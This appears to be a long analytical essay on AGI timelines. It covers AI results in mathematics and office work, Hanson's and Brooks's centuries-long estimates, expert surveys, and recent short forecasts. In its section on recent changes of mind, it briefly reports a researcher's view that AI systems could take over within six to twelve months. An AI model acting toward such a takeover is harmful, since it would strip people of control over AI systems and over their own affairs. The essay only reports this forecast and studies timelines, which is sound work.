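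Most of Landgrebe and Smith's complaints about benchmarks don't apply here. No answer existed beforehand, so none could have leaked. The marking is also hard to fool for VP ≠ VNP, because both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks each logical step regardless of how long, confident or well formatted the proof is. If the companies tried thousands of problems and announced only the successes, that would matter to a customer who wanted to know how reliable the system was, but one success is still enough to refute a claim that no machine could do it.

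The machines probably recombined methods from existing papers, as mathematicians do. If doing so is enough to settle a question that experts had worked on for more than forty years, then the prediction about material absent from training is wrong, at least for mathematics.

However, the restriction to mathematics is a serious limitation. The rules of proof never change, and a machine can immediately check whether it has followed them. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, mathematics is about as far from a complex system as a subject can be. They could give up their prediction about unfamiliar material and still maintain that machines will fail where the rules change and nobody can immediately check the answer.

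### Work that is hard to check

Engineers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures that focus on programming and mathematics, but warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

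*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how AI models did on some tasks in METR's November update that had no clear right answer. The models were asked to design new tests of AI systems and produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved at designing tests. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

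Epoch AI ran a broader trial on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the models by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round, which covered six models. Staff marked the work by hand, and no model met the standard for an employee on any task.

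The marks were higher than that suggests. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An employer can still reject work that earns most of the marks. For example, a report with accurate figures and tidy charts is not much use if it misses the main finding, and the models were bad at picking out main findings. They also reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a particular handicap because a worker who can't see that a draft is weak has no reason to improve it.

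Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The overall result is good evidence that none of these models was AGI by any definition that requires doing most office jobs, but it is weak evidence about what machines can ever do. In October the best average had been 65%, and when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed all the tasks he set.

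Figures from inside OpenAI show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is much weaker than METR's 50% on 27-hour tasks, even allowing for differences between the models.

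Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR-style estimates imply for similar models. The two differ by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The comparison is rough, because he infers the METR-style figures from an index of other benchmarks. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the experiments that staff request rest on ideas that don't work, neither a human nor a machine could complete 80% of them. Even so, a difference this large makes it unwise to treat METR's horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment that a machine can take over.

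OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Soon after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman of OpenAI had already said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or named a test, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed.

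No test for artificial general intelligence is generally accepted, and Astra's record is patchy. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers cannot explain. Astra's scores on ordinary benchmarks range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks, and a machine would have to complete at least eight of them to give strong evidence of generality.

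OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and it has a test of professional tasks called GDPval. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves open whether the model meets the company's standard.

Physical work is the largest untested area. The Wozniak coffee test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which a model that works through text and a screen can't attempt without a body. Other machines do some physical jobs well. Waymo has published comparisons in which its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, but those cars can't do other kinds of physical work. This gap matters for definitions based on jobs, since cooks, nurses and plumbers make up a good part of the workforce, but it hardly affects Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which leaves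 out physical skills.

The AGI Society raises another difficulty, about a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI disclosed within days of the claims about Astra. The problem asks whether the equations for flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Independent experts had not yet scrutinised the proof when the AGI Society wrote. Even if it is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than what Astra can do. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", and "jagged" seems right for all these systems. Judging by Epoch's trial, it was premature to claim that AGI had arrived by late 2026 under any definition that requires a machine to do most jobs as well as the people who hold them.

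### Which impossibility claims this evidence affects

The results count most strongly against claims that a particular ability is beyond any computer. Ordinary digital computers have found a proof that experts had missed for decades and worked out the rules of a game without being told them, so neither ability depends on quantum states in microtubules or on any process that a program cannot reproduce.

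That is awkward for Penrose, who thought mathematical understanding was not computational. He could reply that the machines only derive consequences from axioms, and that people are still needed to see that the axioms are true. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem is unaffected, because a proof in Lean is a derivation within a formal system, and Lucas never denied that machines could produce those.

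VP ≠ VNP was proved without emulating the human neurocognitive system, which Landgrebe and Smith's book called the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. The proof does not refute their general thesis, since only an actual AGI could do that, but it does show that at least some of the most demanding intellectual work can be done another way. Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that present systems are decoys is harder to test, because they expect a decoy to go wrong in an enormous number of situations, and no list of successes can rule that out. Epoch's results are equally consistent with their view and with the view that the models are unfinished.

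Searle's argument is untouched, because he allowed that a machine without understanding could give perfect answers.

The remaining possibility is that no single machine could combine all the necessary abilities. Different systems hold different records, but a program that passed each problem to the best system for it would itself be one machine with all their skills. It would still lack any skill that none of them had. The missing skills may include judging which research is worth doing, and learning a new job over several months and remembering it. Machines were still weak at both in 2026, but nobody has given a sound argument that either differs in principle from what they had already learned to do.

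## The estimate of two centuries or more

Some of the longest forecasts from people who know the field put AGI two centuries or more away. That figure comes mainly from the economist Robin Hanson, who used experts' answers to a question about progress to calculate that it would take two to four centuries, and from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who guessed the year 2200. Neither man argued that AGI is impossible, and Hanson's calculation assumes that the field will reach human level if it keeps progressing.

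### Hanson's question

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to one of the field's conferences to present a paper. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and thought 7.9% described something important in the video.

Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, then asked how far AI had come in twenty years, as a fraction of the distance from where it had started to human-level ability. For the areas he knew best, which used probability theory, he guessed 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. If progress continues at the same pace, the whole journey takes

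20 years ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years.

Twenty of those years had already passed, so 180 to 380 remained, which gives a date between 2192 and 2392. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that there was "at least a century to go", and perhaps a great many centuries.

He kept asking experts the question until 2017, at workshops, at private events and after talks, and collected about fifteen answers. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because he thought they could otherwise pick areas that had happened to do well. The last column below shows the result of applying his formula to each answer.

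| Asked in | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Pace | Human level, at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | steady | 2192–2392 |
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | steady | 2392 |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 2192 |
| 2013 | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not given | after 3990 |
| 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | not given | 2093 |
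| 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | not given | before 1993 |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | after 3990 |
| 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | slower | 2394 |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 2195 |
| 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | faster | 2395 |
| 2016 | Language | 10% | faster | 2196 |
| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | faster | 2396 |
| 2017 | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given | after 5990 |

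AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) counts three respondents who thought the pace of progress was steady, four who thought it was rising and two who thought it was falling. Six gave no answer, or perhaps Hanson didn't ask them. Three of the four who saw acceleration answered in 2015 or 2016, and all three said it had begun within the previous few years. That fits the history of the field, because neural networks with many layers overtook older methods of labelling images in 2012, after Hanson's first respondents had answered.

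Hanson's estimate also depended on the route to AGI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he said that computers as capable as the brain would take two to four centuries without brain emulation, but only "a century or so" with it.

### Brooks's guess

Brooks has worked in AI since 1976, and one of the companies he founded has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots. When IEEE Spectrum asked him about computers as capable as the brain, he instead estimated, without a formula, when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. This is a harder target than AGI because it includes consciousness. His answer was "well over 100 years", and maybe many hundreds. He gave 50 to 100 years for a machine that matched a dog.

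The year 2200 comes from Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews. Ford asked 23 people for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined, and the other 18 gave years ranging from 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, from Brooks. The average was 2099, and it is still about 2093 without Brooks's guess.

Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported another of Brooks's remarks, that AI was only 1% of the way to human intelligence. The field was then 62 years old, counting from the summer workshop that launched it. At that pace, the whole distance would take 6,200 years. To finish by 2200, AI would have to advance about 34 times as fast, on average, as it had up to 2018. So unless Brooks meant the 1% only as a figure of speech, even the best-known late date depends on progress speeding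 up greatly, rather than continuing at the steady pace in Hanson's estimate.

His reasons have more to do with how technologies develop. Brooks (2026) argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea typically needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. For example, the first mathematical models of neurons appeared in 1943, the version that today's networks still resemble was established by 1960, and the breakthrough in labelling images came in 2012. After the demonstration, he says, software usually takes another twenty years or more to spread, and reshaping the world economy takes over fifty.

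The history is sound, but the last two of those delays matter only for some definitions. If AGI means a machine that can do everything people do, it arrives when the first such machine works, even if nobody buys one for twenty years. The delay in research matters more, provided that AGI depends on new ideas. If AGI only requires improving existing methods, most of that delay may be over.

### What "5% of the way" means

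AI progress has no agreed unit, so a figure such as "5% of the way" can't be checked as it could be on a road, and the choice of unit can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a translation program gets 48% of sentences wrong, and twenty years later its successor gets 24% wrong, while human translators get 1.5% wrong. This progress can be measured correctly in either percentage points or halvings of the error rate. In percentage points, the field has covered 24 of the 46.5 points it needed, or 52% of the way, and Hanson's formula gives 19 more years. But engineers often find that each halving takes about as much work as the last. Getting from 48% to 1.5% takes five halvings, and the field has completed one, or 20% of the way, so the formula gives 80 more years.

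Some of Hanson's experts seem to have found the question awkward. Peter Norvig, an AI researcher, told him that over twenty years speech recognition and machine translation had become usable, and that machines had far surpassed people at finding facts relevant to a query. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists Norvig without a percentage because his answer was hard to fit into the scheme.

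Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggests that the experts may even have changed units between questions. Someone might give progress as a fraction of what was left to do, expect that fraction to grow exponentially, and still report no acceleration because exponential growth seemed normal. Their answer of "5%, steady" would then mean something quite different from what the formula assumes.

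Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide how many subfields must reach human level to count as AGI. AI Impacts assumed half of them. Hanson has argued that a broadly capable machine would need most of them, and so would take even longer than two to four centuries. If it needs them all, AGI has to wait for the slowest one, which is nearly four thousand years away according to the table. If language alone were enough, the more optimistic of the two language experts would put AGI in 2093.

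The list of subfields is itself a problem because it divides AI as researchers did in the 1990s, when translating a sentence, answering a question and summarising a page required separate programs from separate specialists. One large language model now does all three. Some subfields may also turn out to be unnecessary for AGI, just as nobody needed to perfect the mechanical calculator before building a computer. Definitions of AGI that exclude physical skills do not require robotic grasping. Hanson's rule of using the old divisions was a sensible guard against cherry-picking, but it could not allow for a single method that advanced many subfields at once.

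### The same method with more people

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, criticised the way Hanson found his experts, describing them as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Grace worried that Hanson may have inspired agreement or modesty in the people he surveyed, because he asked them in conversation and their answers agreed with his own view.

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in a larger 2016 survey. Each respondent said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level that area had covered in that time. AI Impacts then applied Hanson's formula to both sets of answers, counting the years from 2020.

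| Whose answers | People | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |

The same method gives 2392 with one group of people and 2056 with the other. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years of experience. Limiting the 2016 survey to such people raises its median to 142 years, but this is still well under half of Hanson's figure and is based on eight people.

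Veterans may give longer estimates because they have a better sense of how much remains to be done. Or they may be averaging over slow early decades that newcomers never saw, in which case the newcomers' answers better reflect the current pace. This averaging can account for only part of the difference. If the pace of progress had doubled every ten years, someone with twenty years in a field would have seen a slower average pace than someone with five, and their estimate would be about 1.6 times as long. The veterans' estimate was nearly six times as long as that of people with under ten years' experience. The rest of the gap may come from enthusiasm among the young, differences between subfields, or the small number of veterans.

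Hanson defended his method in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He argued that people who predict a date for human-level AI are thinking about something remote and abstract, so they trust simple theories and neglect messy details. He also noted that they give much later dates for when most people will lose their jobs to machines, although the two events should come close together. A question about progress in their own area keeps them closer to things they know.

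A researcher can remember what programs could do twenty years ago, but the formula also depends on the distance still to go, which nobody has experienced. The fractional answers were also inconsistent. In the 2016 survey, the median was 32 years for people who described their area as machine learning in general and 44 years for those in narrower areas, as if the whole field would reach human level before its parts did.

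### What happens if the pace changes

In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up. Even modest acceleration makes a very large difference to the result. Let f be the fraction covered in the last twenty years, and suppose that from now on the pace doubles every D years. The time remaining is

T = D · log₂(1 + (20 ln 2 / D) · (1 − f) / f).

| Pace from now on | If 5% took 20 years | If 10% took 20 years |
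|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 years | 180 years |
| Doubles every 40 years | 117 years | 82 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 76 years | 57 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 48 years | 38 years |

If the field is 5% of the way to human level and its pace doubles every decade, it covers another 3.6% in the first ten years, then 7.2%, 14.4% and 28.9% in the next three decades. After twenty years it is 16% of the way there, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the goal is generations away. After forty years it is 59% of the way there, and it covers the remaining 41% in less than eight years.

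The table also shows that the forecast depends almost entirely on the rate of acceleration, and much less on whether the experts said 5% or 10%. At a constant pace, an answer of 5% instead of 10% adds 200 years to the forecast. If the pace doubles every decade, it adds ten. Hanson's survey recorded only whether the experts had noticed any acceleration, not how fast it was.

Critics give another reason to doubt that the pace should stay constant. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, computers became about a thousand times more powerful in the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents looked back on. If that increase accompanied 5% of the progress, nineteen more like it, or a factor of 10⁵⁷, would accompany the other 95%. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of 2012, the result would be 10⁷³ operations per second, which is 10²⁹ times Shulman and Bostrom's highest estimate of the computing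 power needed to rerun evolution. Engineers who know what they are looking for should not need that much unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

A defender of the estimate could reply that ideas, not computing power, limit progress. Hanson can't easily make that argument, because he has suggested that researchers find better algorithms largely because better hardware lets them try more ideas. The calculation makes more sense if later increases in computing power contribute more than earlier ones, which would make progress accelerate. But it does not show how large the acceleration would be, and computing power cannot keep growing at that rate forever. If it stalled well short of what AGI requires, progress could slow instead.

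### Steady progress and early surprises

A forecast of two centuries can also mean very different things for the next few decades. In 2019 Hanson, who considered work on control premature, still thought AGI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He contrasted two ways it might arrive.

If the average wait for AGI is 200 years, the chance of getting it within thirty years depends on how it comes about. If it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely every year, the chance is 1 in 200 next year and about 14% within thirty years. If it requires a great many small advances, it arrives roughly when enough of them have accumulated, perhaps 10% earlier or later than expected, and the chance within thirty years is close to zero.

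Hanson thinks the second picture is closer to the truth. He argues that most innovation consists of small improvements, and that even the big ideas need many small ones to work. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He had also seen impressive demonstrations set off booms of excitement about AI, and thought DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo was in line with seventy years of similar surprises.

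He may well be right that progress comes in small steps, but they do not have to come at a constant rate. METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months through a long series of new models, with no single leap responsible for most of the gain. Smooth progress means that AGI will not appear from nowhere, but progress could still speed up more than anyone expected.

### How the estimate has fared

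Hanson gave a more specific date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written in the early 2020s, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news. His median was roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on it. His main evidence was that the world economy still paid AI far less than it paid ordinary computers, and computers far less than people. He also described leaving graduate school in physics for AI research after a wave of AI demonstrations in 1983 convinced him that machines would soon overtake people at most kinds of thinking.

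He thought brain emulations slightly more likely than language models to get there first, so the 2150 date covers both routes. The comparable figure from 2017 is the "century or so" with emulation, which would end a little before 2150. He therefore probably hadn't shortened his estimate of two to four centuries.

Brooks has not softened his position either. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed his dated 2018 predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023, but did not foresee that it would be language models. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July, Brooks (2026) kept his later milestones. He expects no AI system with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no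 robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. When a reader of his August essay suggested that technology cycles were getting shorter, he replied that every generation makes the mistake of thinking its time is different.

His record deserves some respect, particularly on robots and driverless cars, where companies promised much more than they delivered. But it is weaker support for 2200 than it looks, because most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", which can fail only if something happens too soon. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have an excellent score for decades. The scorecard also mostly covers physical machines working in the everyday world, where AI has progressed most slowly.

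The dates are still untested, because no machine had clearly met the stricter definitions of AGI by late 2026 and 2150 is a long way off. But forecasts this late have become unusual. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the more cautious guest, Ege Erdil, had a median of 2040 for full automation. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred.

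Hanson's method also predicts how fast AI should progress before the dates he gives, and those predictions have done worse than the dates themselves. If AI covers 5 to 10% of the distance to human level every twenty years, it should have covered another 3.5 to 7% between 2012 and 2026. In 2012 the impressive demonstration was a program that described videos in sentences that were usually false. By 2026 AI systems were completing day-long programming jobs and proving long-open conjectures. The table puts human-level analogical reasoning in 2392. ARC Prize's private puzzles test something close to it, since a solver has to apply a pattern from a few examples to a new case, and the top score on one set nearly quadrupled in a year. The puzzles cover only part of the subfield, but that gain is hard to reconcile with progress of 5% every twenty years.

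The constant pace has held up better in robotics. Brooks wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter.

So the experts' memories may have been accurate. They had watched AI advance slowly for twenty years, and most of the early ones had seen no sign of the pace changing. The mistake was to assume that the next few centuries would be like those two decades. AGI could still take until 2150 or 2200 if some abilities, such as learning a job over several months or judging which research is worth doing, turn out to be far harder than anything machines have learned so far. A case for those dates would have to rest on the difficulty of such abilities, and the answers Hanson collected between 2012 and 2017 no longer help much with that.

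## What surveys and forecasters say

Hanson worked out his dates from what experts told him about past progress. In most surveys, experts give a date directly, typically within this century or early in the next. Their answers are hard to compare because pollsters have asked different people about different milestones, and only some pollsters offered "never" as an option.

### Who has answered "never"

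Müller and Bostrom did offer it. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people: participants in one conference on the philosophy of AI and two on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies. The response rate was 65% among the AGI conference-goers and 10% in the Greek association, so people already interested in AGI were probably overrepresented.

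Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming that science continued without major disruption. For each probability they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The most cited authors gave a later median year, 2050, for a 50% chance.

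A respondent who ticked "never" for 90% thought the chance of such a machine would never reach 90%, but might still have put it at 85%. Just two of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for 10%, the only answer that came close to saying that such a machine was impossible.

Other polls have produced many more "never" answers. Participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, answered multiple-choice questions, and Müller and Bostrom later published some of the results. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked members of AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, about superintelligence. About 25% of respondents said it would never happen, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* (2025).

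| Asked in | Milestone | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| 2006 | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 21% |
| 2006 | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 14% |
| 2012–13 | A 90% chance of a machine that can do most professions | 16.5% |
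| 2012–13 | A 50% chance of one | 4.1% |
| 2012–13 | A 10% chance of one | 1.2% |
| 2016 | Superintelligence | about 25% |

The three figures from 2006 come from the same day of one conference, so the wording of the question must account for much of the difference between them. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a very high standard. Someone could believe that no machine will ever have a sense of humour and still expect machines to do every office job. Etzioni's figure has a similar problem, because a respondent who expected machines to match people but never greatly exceed them would also have answered "never". In the same poll, 92% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Excluding those who answered "never" leaves about two-thirds of respondents, who expected it eventually. One of them wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

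People also give "never" answers rather casually. When Müller and Bostrom's respondents were given a list of research approaches that might lead to a human-level machine, 17.8% of them, about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven ticked "never" when asked when there would be an even chance of such a machine, so most of the thirty apparently gave a date after saying that no method would help to achieve it.

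### All tasks and all jobs

The research project AI Impacts has run the largest surveys, covering people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the date for a 50% chance as 2061 in the first survey and 2059 in the second. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047, twelve years earlier than in the survey about a year before. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys.

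AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. In 2023, respondents gave an even chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The two answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job. Respondents may have pictured separate pieces of work when asked about tasks, and the whole job of a nurse or judge when asked about occupations.

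*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports this gap but describes the earlier milestone in Müller and Bostrom's words, as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. A gap of several decades would make sense with that easier milestone, but AI Impacts used a harder one, and under it the respondents as a group contradicted themselves. Their date for jobs had been 2164 a year earlier, so they are unlikely to have held firm views about it.

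Newer polling shows a similar pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Some of those workers are electricians and carers, who may be right to expect that AI will be capable of such a discovery by 2030 but still unable to do that much of their work. Others probably find it easier to imagine a machine doing a scientist's job than their own.

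The AI Impacts dates are almost no help in estimating how many researchers think AGI is impossible. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These curves all eventually reach a 100% probability, so the method would treat a respondent who saw no chance of AGI as expecting it very late.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026.

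The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80%, and the year at 2047.

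The 2050 date therefore leaves out the other 20%, which covers several different outcomes. AGI might be impossible, it might arrive in 2120, or a war or a ban might prevent it. The machine might also exist while half the panel refused to call it AGI, which is plausible given the arguments over GPT-6 Astra. Doubt about whether AGI is possible accounts for at most 20 percentage points of the median expert's answer, and probably far fewer.

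A forecast of what a panel will say can differ from a forecast of what will happen. In LEAP's first round, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best described the state of AI. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. If everyone was sure that exactly 23% of panellists would choose that scenario, everyone would also be sure that most of the panel would reject it. The AGI question mostly avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority, but it still dates AGI to the year when the panel agrees, which could be later than the year when the machine first works.

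### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, gives much earlier dates. The group mostly forecasts narrower milestones than AGI. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts for this milestone, assuming that companies go as fast as they can.

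| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their favourite simple method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast in August 2026, and that the figure would be about 20 once AI could replace them. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. It then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

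log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

and gives a date of May 2028.

Nobody knows the present speed-up precisely. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4. This uncertainty shifts the date by 20 months, from September 2027 with a starting speed-up of 4 to May 2029 with one of 1.2. The date depends more on whether the gain keeps doubling.

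In November the group moved its forecast dates earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this by November was less than 4%.

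All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues tried several other extrapolations, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of these use figures from the same company, including its employees' opinions of their own productivity, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

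A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be AGI, since it might be useless at running a hospital or arguing a case in court. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is closer to AGI, and the abilities it requires are at least as demanding as those in LEAP's definition. So an easier target can't explain why the project's date is around 2028 and LEAP's is around 2050. LEAP's panellists answered before METR's report, which may explain some of the gap. The rest probably comes mainly from how much each group expects AI to speed up its own development.

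### Recent changes of mind

Other forecasters have changed their minds since METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were only catching up with evidence they had ignored for months, and that some are now overreacting.

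Forecasts have moved later too. *AI 2027* had a superhuman AI researcher appearing in 2027, but by August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, his forecast was back to 2027. Todd notes that the scenario described what its authors thought was the most likely course of events, not their median forecast, so some of this movement may not reflect a real change in their views.

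The LEAP panel's forecasts have been much steadier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then asked them again about nine months later. 15% raised their answer by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% changed it by one level or less.

Researchers' support for a slowdown could also affect when AGI arrives. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This does not mean that they expect AGI soon, since someone who thinks it is centuries away could want a slowdown because of fraud or cyberattacks. But the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial slowdown in its forecasts.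 A slowdown could delay AGI well beyond 2027 even if the group is right about the technology.

### How the forecasts have scored

Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

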